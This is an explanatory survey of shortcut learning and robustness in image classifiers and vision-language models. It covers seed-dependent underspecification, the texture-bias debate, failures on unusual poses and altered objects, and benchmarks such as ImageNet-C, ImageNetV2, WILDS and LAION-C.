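The way people assemble a dataset can create shortcuts of this kind. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether a single image property, such as sharpness, is enough to separate COVID-19 cases from the rest. Sharpness and contrast were each enough in COVIDx, an early public collection from computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts that nobody has thought to check for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically usable systems.

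### Models that differ only in their random seed

If grass and shape both matched the animal in every training picture, no picture would show which cue to follow when they disagree. A classifier that used only grass and one that used only shape would both score 100% on the ordinary test. If every background were reversed, the grass classifier would score 0% and the shape classifier would still score 100%.

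*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. It illustrates this with a standard epidemic model in which β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early data can be used to estimate only that difference. Growth is 0.1 per day both when β = 0.2 and D = 10 and when β = 0.6 and D = 2. But at the peak, about 15% of the population is infected at once in the first case and 1.5% in the second.

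To look for the same problem in image classifiers, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They also adapted BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection, to ImageNet 30 times with different random choices. The table gives average accuracy and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation between copies, both in percentage points. The altered pictures use the strongest setting of each alteration.

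| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |

The ResNet-50 copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. The correlations between a copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures and its accuracy on altered ones were too weak to distinguish from zero, so a developer who chose the copy with the best ordinary score would in effect be choosing at random how well it handled pixelation.

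Still, the seed explains only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50s' accuracy by an average of 56 percentage points, while the spread between copies was only 2.4 points, so all of them failed badly.

Models with similar accuracy can also give different answers to the same inputs. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions, the ResNet-50 copies averaged 26% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Yet on average, two copies disagreed on 51% of the pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes. In some of these disagreements, both answers were wrong.

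The seed can also determine how much a model relies on a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of the language model BERT and adapted each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. On the ordinary test, every model's ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then took sentences about people in different professions, such as a doctor, and measured how much closer each model rated them to the same sentence about a woman than to the same sentence about a man. Across professions, the correlation between this difference and the share of women in the job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the model. Some models relied on gender stereotypes far more than others with nearly the same test score.

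The researchers found smaller effects in medical systems. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on pictures from a camera type not used in training than on the ordinary test set. Two of the copies had similar calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. Copies of a network that classifies skin conditions varied in accuracy on one skin type somewhat more than chance would explain, but the researchers call that result exploratory.

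*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies the same idea to comparisons between medical-imaging models. If a new model beats an old one by a small margin, the difference may come from the random seeds. The paper uses simulations to work out how much more evidence researchers need once they allow for this.

Underspecification differs from the cow example with the 95% background, where using the background improves the score. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of problem a structural failure, and they cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious spots. Retraining with another seed would not help, because any network that gets the best possible score on such data has to use the ink. If the failure comes from underspecification, one of the equally accurate copies may handle the unusual inputs well, but developers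 need a different test to find it.

### The texture debate

The best-known claim about shortcuts in machine vision is that networks recognise objects by texture, whereas people use shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 of these pictures to people and to four convolutional networks (CNNs). Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers and 22.1% of ResNet-50's matched the shape. For the other three networks, the figure was between 17% and 43%.

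Networks can do well on ImageNet using texture alone. The same paper reports on a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures. When the researchers repainted the whole dataset in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless, a network of this kind trained on the repainted pictures reached only 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them classified 81% of the conflicting pictures by shape, so the ResNet-50 design does not force a network to use texture.

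Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached a similar conclusion without repainting any images. They found that networks learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture if the labels require it. One cause of the texture answers was training on random crops, a common practice that often cuts off part of an object's outline. With larger crops, added blur, noise and colour changes, and longer training, ResNet-50's share of shape answers rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022), in *BiasBed*, tested other published remedies more strictly and found that some had no significant effect.

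Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the original test. The texture in the pictures also included colour and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture than shape to use. People answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

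They also argue that a network can follow one cue when cues conflict and still be able to use another. The cow classifier, for example, follows the background whenever the cues conflict, so a conflict test would record no answers based on shape. But if someone replaced every background with plain grey, leaving shape as the only evidence, the classifier would still be right 90% of the time.

Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed the surfaces to reduce texture, and removed the colour. The table shows the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures. CLIP is a vision-language model, trained on pictures together with text.

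| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled, 6 × 6 grid | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The finer shuffle lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by far the most, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relied mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of an object's parts. However, the alterations were not equally strong, which weakens the comparison. By the paper's measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in a picture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Smoothing might have lowered accuracy further if it had removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no alteration removes a cue completely, and that shuffling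 adds artificial edges that could themselves confuse a network.

Ordinary ImageNet networks did usually give the texture answer when texture and shape conflicted, so the original observation still holds. But ResNet-50 behaved very differently after different training, which contradicts the claim that convolutional networks are texture-biased by nature. Both sets of experiments also suggest that networks with basic training depend more than people do on small-scale detail, whether one calls it texture or local shape. It is less clear that relying more on shape would make networks safer on unusual inputs. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work in which neither kind of bias reliably predicted how well a network generalises.

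Of all the models tested, CLIP came closest to people, but the test used clear pictures in 16 everyday categories. A model can pass it and still use a background or a hospital's marker as a shortcut, because the test altered only shape, texture and colour.

The cues that matter also depend on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on medical pictures and found that removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the datasets that had colour. This reliance may be appropriate, because colour is often a real sign of disease, for instance in skin conditions. But the network would lose the same accuracy in this test if the colours came from one clinic's camera, and only testing it on pictures from other clinics could show whether it relied on the disease or the camera.

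## Unusual views and altered objects in machine vision

An overturned bus has the same wheels, windows and paint as an upright one. A dog with five legs has an ordinary head, coat and tail, and each of its legs looks normal. Both inputs combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement. They are cases of covariate shift, since the overturned bus is still a bus and the correct number of legs is still the number in the picture.

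### Objects at unusual angles

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested image classifiers on computer-generated pictures of 30 objects found on or near roads, such as school buses, fire trucks and traffic lights. They could turn each object to any angle and move it sideways, closer or farther away. The background was a plain colour, so there were no clues from the scene. The main network, an ordinary ImageNet classifier called Inception-v3, correctly named 83% of the rendered objects from common viewpoints, compared with 77% of ImageNet's own photographs. The rendering itself therefore did not make the objects hard to recognise.

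The researchers then chose positions and angles at random. For the median object, the network was right in only 3% of these poses. It recognised a fire truck in its usual pose with a confidence of 0.99, but in other poses it called the truck a school bus or a fireboat, both with a confidence of 0.98. Most errors were less confident, with a typical confidence of 0.21, compared with 0.41 for correct answers. Still, errors with a confidence of at least 0.7 occurred across the whole range of angles and placed the 30 objects in 797 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

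The 97% error rate on random poses can't be taken as the failure rate of a camera on a real road, because real buses are nearly always upright and the random poses included objects so far away that they looked tiny. Most of the network's correct answers were for objects close to the camera. In a separate test, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses the network had recognised and changed one angle at a time. A turn of 8 to 10 degrees could cause an error.

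ResNet-50 also failed on 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified, and YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different dataset, failed on 75.5%. The high overlap with ResNet-50 is expected, because two classifiers that each fail on 97% of random poses would share nearly all their failures anyway. Adding misclassified poses of the 30 objects to the training data did not help a network recognise other objects of the same classes.

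### People and networks on the same poses

Some poses are hard for people too. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and models the same pictures, without backgrounds, of 51 kinds of object, upright and rotated. They had to choose between the correct label and a wrong one that another network, EfficientNet, had ranked highly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

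Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, and another twelve saw it for 150 milliseconds. A flickering pattern followed immediately to interrupt further processing of the image. Everyone then saw the same pictures again with no time limit and took about two seconds on average to answer.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
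| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

People recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones when they had unlimited time, but did about as badly as the image classifiers when they had only 40 milliseconds. The last five rows show vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. The two Gemini models came closest to people with unlimited time. Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, perhaps partly because any answer other than the two labels counted as wrong. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

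The choice of pictures widened the measured gap between people and classifiers. Nearly half of the rotated pictures were ones that EfficientNet had misclassified, and other networks tend to fail where it fails. The five classifiers averaged 54% on those pictures and 80% on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet got right, while people did equally well on both sets. The selection does not explain the whole gap, because even on the easier set the best classifier reached only 82%, while people with unlimited time were nearly perfect.

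People at 40 milliseconds and image classifiers have similar scores, but they make different mistakes. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the pictures by chance alone. Ollikka and colleagues therefore measured agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two viewers matched on 79% of the pictures, κ would be (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.5. By this measure, the classifiers' errors agreed with one another significantly more than with people's. The classifiers called a rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while people saw that its overall structure was wrong for one. People mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, which has a similar outline, but the classifiers recognised it, possibly from the fine pattern on its body. These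 are only a few examples, but they fit the evidence in the previous section that networks with basic training depend more on small-scale detail than people do.

It is unclear what people do with the extra time. For roughly the first 80 milliseconds, visual signals travel mostly from the eye onwards. Later brain areas then begin sending signals back to earlier ones, and the flickering pattern probably interrupts this feedback. With more time, people can also collect more detail or move their eyes across the object. An image classifier makes a single pass through its layers however long the picture stays available. Ollikka and colleagues also could not determine why Gemini did so well. It may have compared the picture with each of the two labels, as people could, or learned from different training data.

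### Extra legs and extra stripes

Altering a well-known object tests whether a model answers from the picture or from what is usually true. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a third leg to pictures of 23 birds and a fifth leg to pictures of 68 mammals. They also changed the number of stripes on shoe logos, stars on flags, pieces on chessboards and lines on game boards. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

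Vo and colleagues tested five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the ordinary pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers matched the researchers' predictions, which were based on common knowledge or, for the grids, on the surrounding pattern.

| Altered pictures | Correct | Predicted wrong answer |
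|---|---|---|
| Legs of animals | 2% | 94% |
| Parts of car and shoe logos | 6% | 93% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9% | 89% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 26% | 68% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2% | 93% |
| Marks in one odd cell of a patterned grid | 22% | 43% |
| Optical illusions | 51% | 49% |

The illusions raise the average because they came with yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives about 50%. Without the illusions, average accuracy was 11%. The researchers invented the patterns in the grids, so no model could have memorised them. The models still often reported the number of marks that the neighbouring cells would suggest, so the expectation can come from the rest of the picture as well as from memory.

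The perfect score on ordinary pictures shows that the models knew the usual numbers, but not that they could count, since a model could answer "four" for every ordinary dog without looking at its legs. This matters most for the game boards. An altered Go board has 18 or 20 lines in one direction instead of 19, so a model that counts poorly would fail on it even if it had never seen the game.

Changing the instructions improved accuracy only slightly. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible raised average accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and asking them to check their answer raised it by 2.7. For the animal pictures, asking them to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy from 2.1% to 2.8%. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture lowered average accuracy by 4.5 points.

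Tools that let a model crop and enlarge the picture also made little difference overall. With them, o4-mini's accuracy rose from 23% to 25% on the largest version of each picture. It used the tools on only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy on those was 52%. The model chose when to use the tools, so using them every time might not raise its overall accuracy to 52%. On the animals, it was right only 8% of the time even when it used them.

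Models trained to point at each object they count did much better. Moondream, with 2 billion parameters, reached 74% on the animals. Molmo-72B reached 49%, and 90% on the questions where it pointed. Most of the extra legs were therefore clear enough for a model to find. GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues tested later, scored 31% overall, with 85% on the chess pieces but only 5% on the animals.

### Results for models released in 2026

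*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, could count in 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. Most of the counts were small, so that difficulty with counting would not be the main cause of errors. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. The models gave the usual count for 39% of the altered pictures and some other wrong count for 11%.

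The failure therefore persisted in models released in 2026, though the results do not show how much it had shrunk. The average of 49.5% is not directly comparable with the 17% that Vo and colleagues found, because the pictures were different and these questions had four answer options, so guessing would give 25%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. The best result on altered pictures was 64.6%, from Gemma-4-31B, whose weights anyone can download. Neither GPT-5.6 Luna nor Claude Sonnet 5 was its developer's most capable model, and these results are for models with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

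When Alzahrani and colleagues turned on reasoning in four models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Warning all 16 models that some pictures were digitally altered raised their average accuracy by 4.3 points. Neither change came close to closing the 42-point gap in accuracy between ordinary and altered pictures.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tested whether eight models did better when given a crop or an enlargement of the altered part of a picture. The best of these aids raised accuracy from about 47% by 4.5 points for GPT-5 and 11.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4. For the six open models, the aids had little effect on accuracy or lowered it. The prompts reminded the models of the usual fact before asking the question, which made the test harder than an ordinary conversation. The test also favoured the aids, because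 the researchers knew where the altered part was, while a model working alone would have to find it.

### Missing the change or overriding it

A model that answers "four" when asked to count the legs of a five-legged dog may have failed to detect the fifth leg, or it may have detected the leg but answered from what it learned about dogs in training. The experiments suggest that both happen.

Vo and colleagues and Alzahrani and colleagues take the high share of usual answers as evidence of prior knowledge, but a model that overlooked one of five legs would also answer "four". Pictures with a part removed are more informative. Overlooking a part cannot explain the usual answer for these, since a model that overlooked one of a dog's three legs would answer "two". Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of pictures with something removed, compared with 22%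 to 36% of those with something added. However, a model might reasonably assume that a three-legged dog's fourth leg is hidden behind another one.

Vo and colleagues also tested whether a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, represents the extra leg internally. Its vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, which a language model uses to write the answer. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones using only those numbers. The probe was right for 95% of new pictures. The complete model was right for 50%, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for more than 99% of the five-legged animals. The probe still reached 89% on the numbers in the language model's last layer, so most of the information was still present there.

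This is the most direct evidence that a model can register a change without using it, but it has two weaknesses. The five-legged pictures had gone through an extra round of editing, so the probe may have detected traces of the editing as well as the extra leg. The same model also did poorly on a task where it had no prior knowledge to rely on. Its accuracy in telling four plain rectangles from five was only 66%, although a probe on its last layer scored 100%. Prior knowledge therefore cannot be the only reason this model fails to use what its encoder has registered.

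Removing cues to an object's identity shows how much prior knowledge affects larger models. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, the five models' average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of predicted wrong answers fell from 76% to 35%. Only about half of that 41-point drop became correct answers. The rest became other wrong answers, as one would expect if the models also had trouble seeing or counting the parts.

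The two problems, defaulting to the usual answer and miscounting, appeared separately when Vo and colleagues told models that an animal had an unusual number of legs and showed them labelled examples. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, so it could often count the legs once it stopped defaulting to the usual number. With the same help, o4-mini's rate of giving the usual answer fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy reached only 8% because most of its answers were other wrong numbers.

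Alzahrani and colleagues tried to weaken recognition more selectively by blurring everything except the parts to be counted. This raised average accuracy by 4.3 points, much less than removing the backgrounds did in the earlier study. But the visible parts could still reveal the subject, since a feathered leg suggests a bird. Replacing the animal's name in the question with "animal" changed almost nothing, so the expectation came mainly from recognising the subject in the picture.

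They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of a picture contributes to later calculations. In one model, the altered parts received 35% more attention when the answer was correct than when it was wrong, and in another 20% more. Artificially increasing these weights raised average accuracy by 3.3 points in 14 open models, which shows that some of the needed information was available. The gain is a best case, because the researchers knew where the altered part was and chose the best of 12 settings for each model. Low attention also does not fit either explanation neatly, because a model that gives little weight to the fifth leg has only partly registered it.

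### What people miss

People also overlook unexpected things in plain view, especially when concentrating on something else. When they have very little time, they make some of the same counting errors as models. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people ordinary and altered animals for 0.2 to 2 seconds.

| Viewing time | Correct on altered animals | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50% | 34% |
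| 0.5 seconds | 70% | 18% |
| 1 second | 83% | 14% |
| 2 seconds | 94% | 5% |

At 0.2 seconds, a third of people's answers were the usual number of legs, so people fall back on prior knowledge too. They still did far better than the five models, which averaged 2% on these pictures with no such time limit.

The people in this comparison were asked to count the legs, which directed their attention to them. Half of the pictures each person saw were altered, so after the first five-legged dog they could expect more. The models received no such warning in the main test. The human scores therefore do not show how often people would notice the extra leg if they were busy with something else or had no reason to count.

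Prior warning probably explains little of the gap, though. Alzahrani and colleagues gave people the same warning about altered pictures that they gave the models, and human accuracy barely changed, from 97.5% to 97.8%. Those figures somewhat overstate how well individuals did, because they are based on the majority answer of 25 people per picture, which can be right even when many of them are wrong. The individual scores at two seconds don't have that problem, and they are still far above the models' scores.

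More time also helps people more reliably than it helps models. For models that reason in text before answering, the nearest equivalent to more time is longer reasoning. Vo and colleagues found that as reasoning grew longer, accuracy on some of their questions rose to about 40% and then fell. Harder questions may lead to longer reasoning, so the extra reasoning did not necessarily cause the errors. When o4-mini could crop and enlarge the pictures, its accuracy kept rising as it spent more time.

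## Measuring robustness to changed inputs

A system is robust to a set of changes on a given task if it still does the task well when its inputs change in those ways. A classifier can be robust to fog but not to odd camera angles, or robust to fog when naming animals but not when reading road signs. "Robust" has no definite meaning without a task and a list of changes, so the result of a robustness test depends on which changes its designers chose.

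A classifier's measured robustness depends on how researchers combine the results from different changes to its inputs. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) define corruption robustness as average accuracy on random pictures altered by corruptions such as blur or snow, with each corruption drawn as often as it occurs in the real world. Adversarial robustness instead measures accuracy under the worst small change that someone could tailor to the classifier. Suppose there are ten equally common corruptions, and each picture has exactly one that fools the classifier. The average accuracy is 90%, but it drops to 0% if an opponent picks the corruption for each picture.

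Worst-group accuracy lies between these extremes. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that identifies land use from satellite pictures. It was right for 55.3% of pictures from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa, its worst region, so its worst-group accuracy was 32.8%. If 95% of the test pictures came from the Americas and the rest from Africa, the average would be 54.2%, which hides the low accuracy in Africa. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the regions' accuracies, so no change in the mix of regions could push it below 32.8%, as long as accuracy within each region stays the same. This guarantee doesn't cover untested regions.

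### Synthetic corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's test pictures. The corruptions are kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, such as pixelation. Each has five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of the test set. Developers are not supposed to train on these versions.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares a classifier f with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. If E is the error rate at severity s of corruption c, the corruption error is

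CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c}(f) / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

A classifier can get a better mCE just by being more accurate on ordinary pictures. Suppose fog raises a classifier's error from 25% to 55%, and AlexNet's from 45% to 75%. The classifier's corruption error is 55/75, or 73%, even though fog adds 30 points to both networks' error. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative version, which first subtracts each network's ordinary error and would give 100% here. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, but they found that relative robustness had hardly changed between AlexNet and the ResNets, so most of the improvement in mCE came from better ordinary accuracy.

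The mCE also gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, although the paper that introduced it defines robustness using each corruption's real-world frequency. For a camera in a foggy harbour, fog should count for much more than JPEG compression.

### Collecting the same test set again

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to change nothing at all. They collected 10,000 new pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's creators had used, from about the same years. As in the original project, paid workers selected the pictures that showed each class. The result, ImageNetV2, should have been as easy as the original test set, but models lost about 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. A straight line fitted the results closely:

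new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The models ranked almost the same on the new test pictures as on the original ones, and each point of accuracy gained on the original set came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one. If accuracy had dropped because researchers had spent years tuning their models to the original pictures, later models should have gained little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably harder in some way.

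They tested this by choosing pictures from the same pool in three ways, using the share of workers who had selected each picture.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average share of workers | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the shares in the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Require a share of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the pictures with the highest shares | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

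All three sets had correct labels, but accuracy varied by about 14 points depending on the set, roughly the full range of accuracy among the convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that the matching could introduce bias, because nobody can measure exactly what share of workers would select each picture. A picture that 60% of workers would select has a 17% chance of getting at least eight votes out of ten. If the pool contains many such pictures, some will get into the test set by luck, and the set will be harder than its average share suggests. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from a flaw in the matching. But *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both test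 sets, so whatever made the new pictures harder affected the networks much more than it affected people.

### Photographs with controlled backgrounds and views

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues designed *ObjectNet* to remove the shortcuts that ordinary photographs offer. They paid workers to photograph household objects with a phone app, using random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The collection has no matching training set, which may help avoid hidden links between training and test pictures, according to TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019). It has 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's. Performance on *ObjectNet* was 40 to 45% lower than on other benchmarks.

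Borji's reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), criticizes the original test for making models classify whole cluttered scenes in which the labelled object was only one of several. When Borji gave the models the object alone, much of the drop disappeared, according to *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021), but a substantial drop remained. The original figure therefore combines the effect of unusual views with the difficulty of identifying which object to name.

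### Hospitals, places and users

The ten datasets in WILDS come from practical uses of machine learning, and each divides its examples into domains, such as the hospital that supplied them. Five of them are:

| Task | What differs between domains | Number of domains |
|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 5 |
| Name animals in camera-trap pictures | Camera | 323 |
| Identify land use from satellites | Year and region | 16 years × 5 regions |
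| Detect toxic online comments | Demographic group mentioned | 16 |
| Judge the sentiment of product reviews | User | 2,586 |

In the tumour and animal tasks, the test examples come from hospitals or cameras that were not in the training data, and the usual score is an average. In the online comments task, every group appears in training, but some are rare, so the score is the accuracy on the worst group. The satellite task tests on images from later years and uses the score for the worst region.

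Models trained with standard methods did substantially worse on the shifted data in all ten datasets, and existing methods for handling such shifts did not remove the gap. Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large drops in performance, so these results don't show that real-world shifts always do harm. They also list shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including a change of location in a driving dataset and a change of users in Yelp reviews.

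### Corruptions that web-trained models have not seen

A corruption tests how a model handles unfamiliar inputs only if the model hasn't trained on it. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that LAION, a huge collection of pictures from the web, contains pictures resembling ImageNet-C's blur, noise, weather and compression. A web-trained model may therefore score high on ImageNet-C because it trained on similar pictures.

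LAION-C uses six distortions that are stranger than those in ImageNet-C. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, one covers it with small stickers cut from other photographs, and one brightens and darkens alternate squares in a checkerboard. The others add geometric shapes, redraw the picture in short vertical lines, or shift pieces of it sideways. By a standard measure of distance between two sets of pictures, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C was about 40 from it.

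The test has 16 broad classes, so guessing would score about 6%. Nineteen people also took it, with 2.5 seconds to view each picture. The table gives the percentage correct, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Viewer | All six distortions | Mosaic | Checkerboard | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best model | 67.5 | 48.8 | 97.2 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 80.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 84.4 | 38.1 |
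| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 23.4 | 7.0 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 63.4 | 35.7 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 53.1 | 29.1 |

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best one already beat the best person overall, though not by seeing as people do. At the highest severity the stickers hid about 92% of the object, and Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that models used what was left of the background. Such a shortcut would fail if the object appeared somewhere unusual.

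A low score could also mean that a distortion had destroyed the information needed to answer. To check, the researchers trained a large web-trained model on the distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and from 45% to 81% on mosaics, so most of the information was still there. The result also shows how quickly the benchmark would lose its value if developers trained on it.

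### Accuracy on the line

The straight-line relationship that Recht and colleagues found turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained or tested more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary data. A line explained 99.6% of the variation for ImageNetV2, 99.0% for CIFAR-10 with added fog and 98.4% for the satellite pictures. On CIFAR-10, older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as neural networks. Training a model for longer or on more data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it.

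The fit is best on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple case. Take two equally common classes whose inputs follow bell curves in d dimensions, with means μ and −μ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ, scaled to length 1, has a probit accuracy of θ·μ/σ. Now let the shift multiply the means by α and the standard deviation by γ, and also move the means by a distance β in a random direction Δ. The new probit accuracy is

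(α/γ) × (θ·μ/σ) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ)

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is close to zero. Without that term, the relationship is a line with slope α/γ for every classifier. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an accuracy of 97.7% falls to 92%, and an accuracy of 84% falls to 76%.

The line doesn't help much in choosing between models with nearly equal ordinary scores. Among D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50, for example, those scores did not predict how well each copy handled pixelation. A trend can hold across models that range from poor to excellent even if models with similar ordinary scores differ unpredictably.

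### Effective robustness

If ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy, a higher score on shifted data may only mean that a model is better in general. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on ordinary data would predict:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f))

Here β is the line fitted to standard models. Suppose a model scores 75% on ordinary pictures, and the line predicts 55% on shifted ones. If the model scores 62% on the shifted pictures, its effective robustness is 7 percentage points. A second model might score 65% on the shifted pictures when the line predicts 66%, so its effective robustness is −1 percentage point. The second model is still more accurate on the shifted pictures, which is usually what a user wants.

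A training method can raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both ordinary and shifted inputs. If a method lowered ordinary accuracy from 75% to 60%, where the line predicts a shifted accuracy of 38%, an actual shifted accuracy of 45% would also give 7 points of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model without the method. If the original model had a shifted accuracy of 55%, the method's relative robustness would be −10 points.

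Models trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that scored each model on its worst answer among neighbouring video frames. But among the ResNet-50s, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, so ordinary training would have given better results on the same frames.

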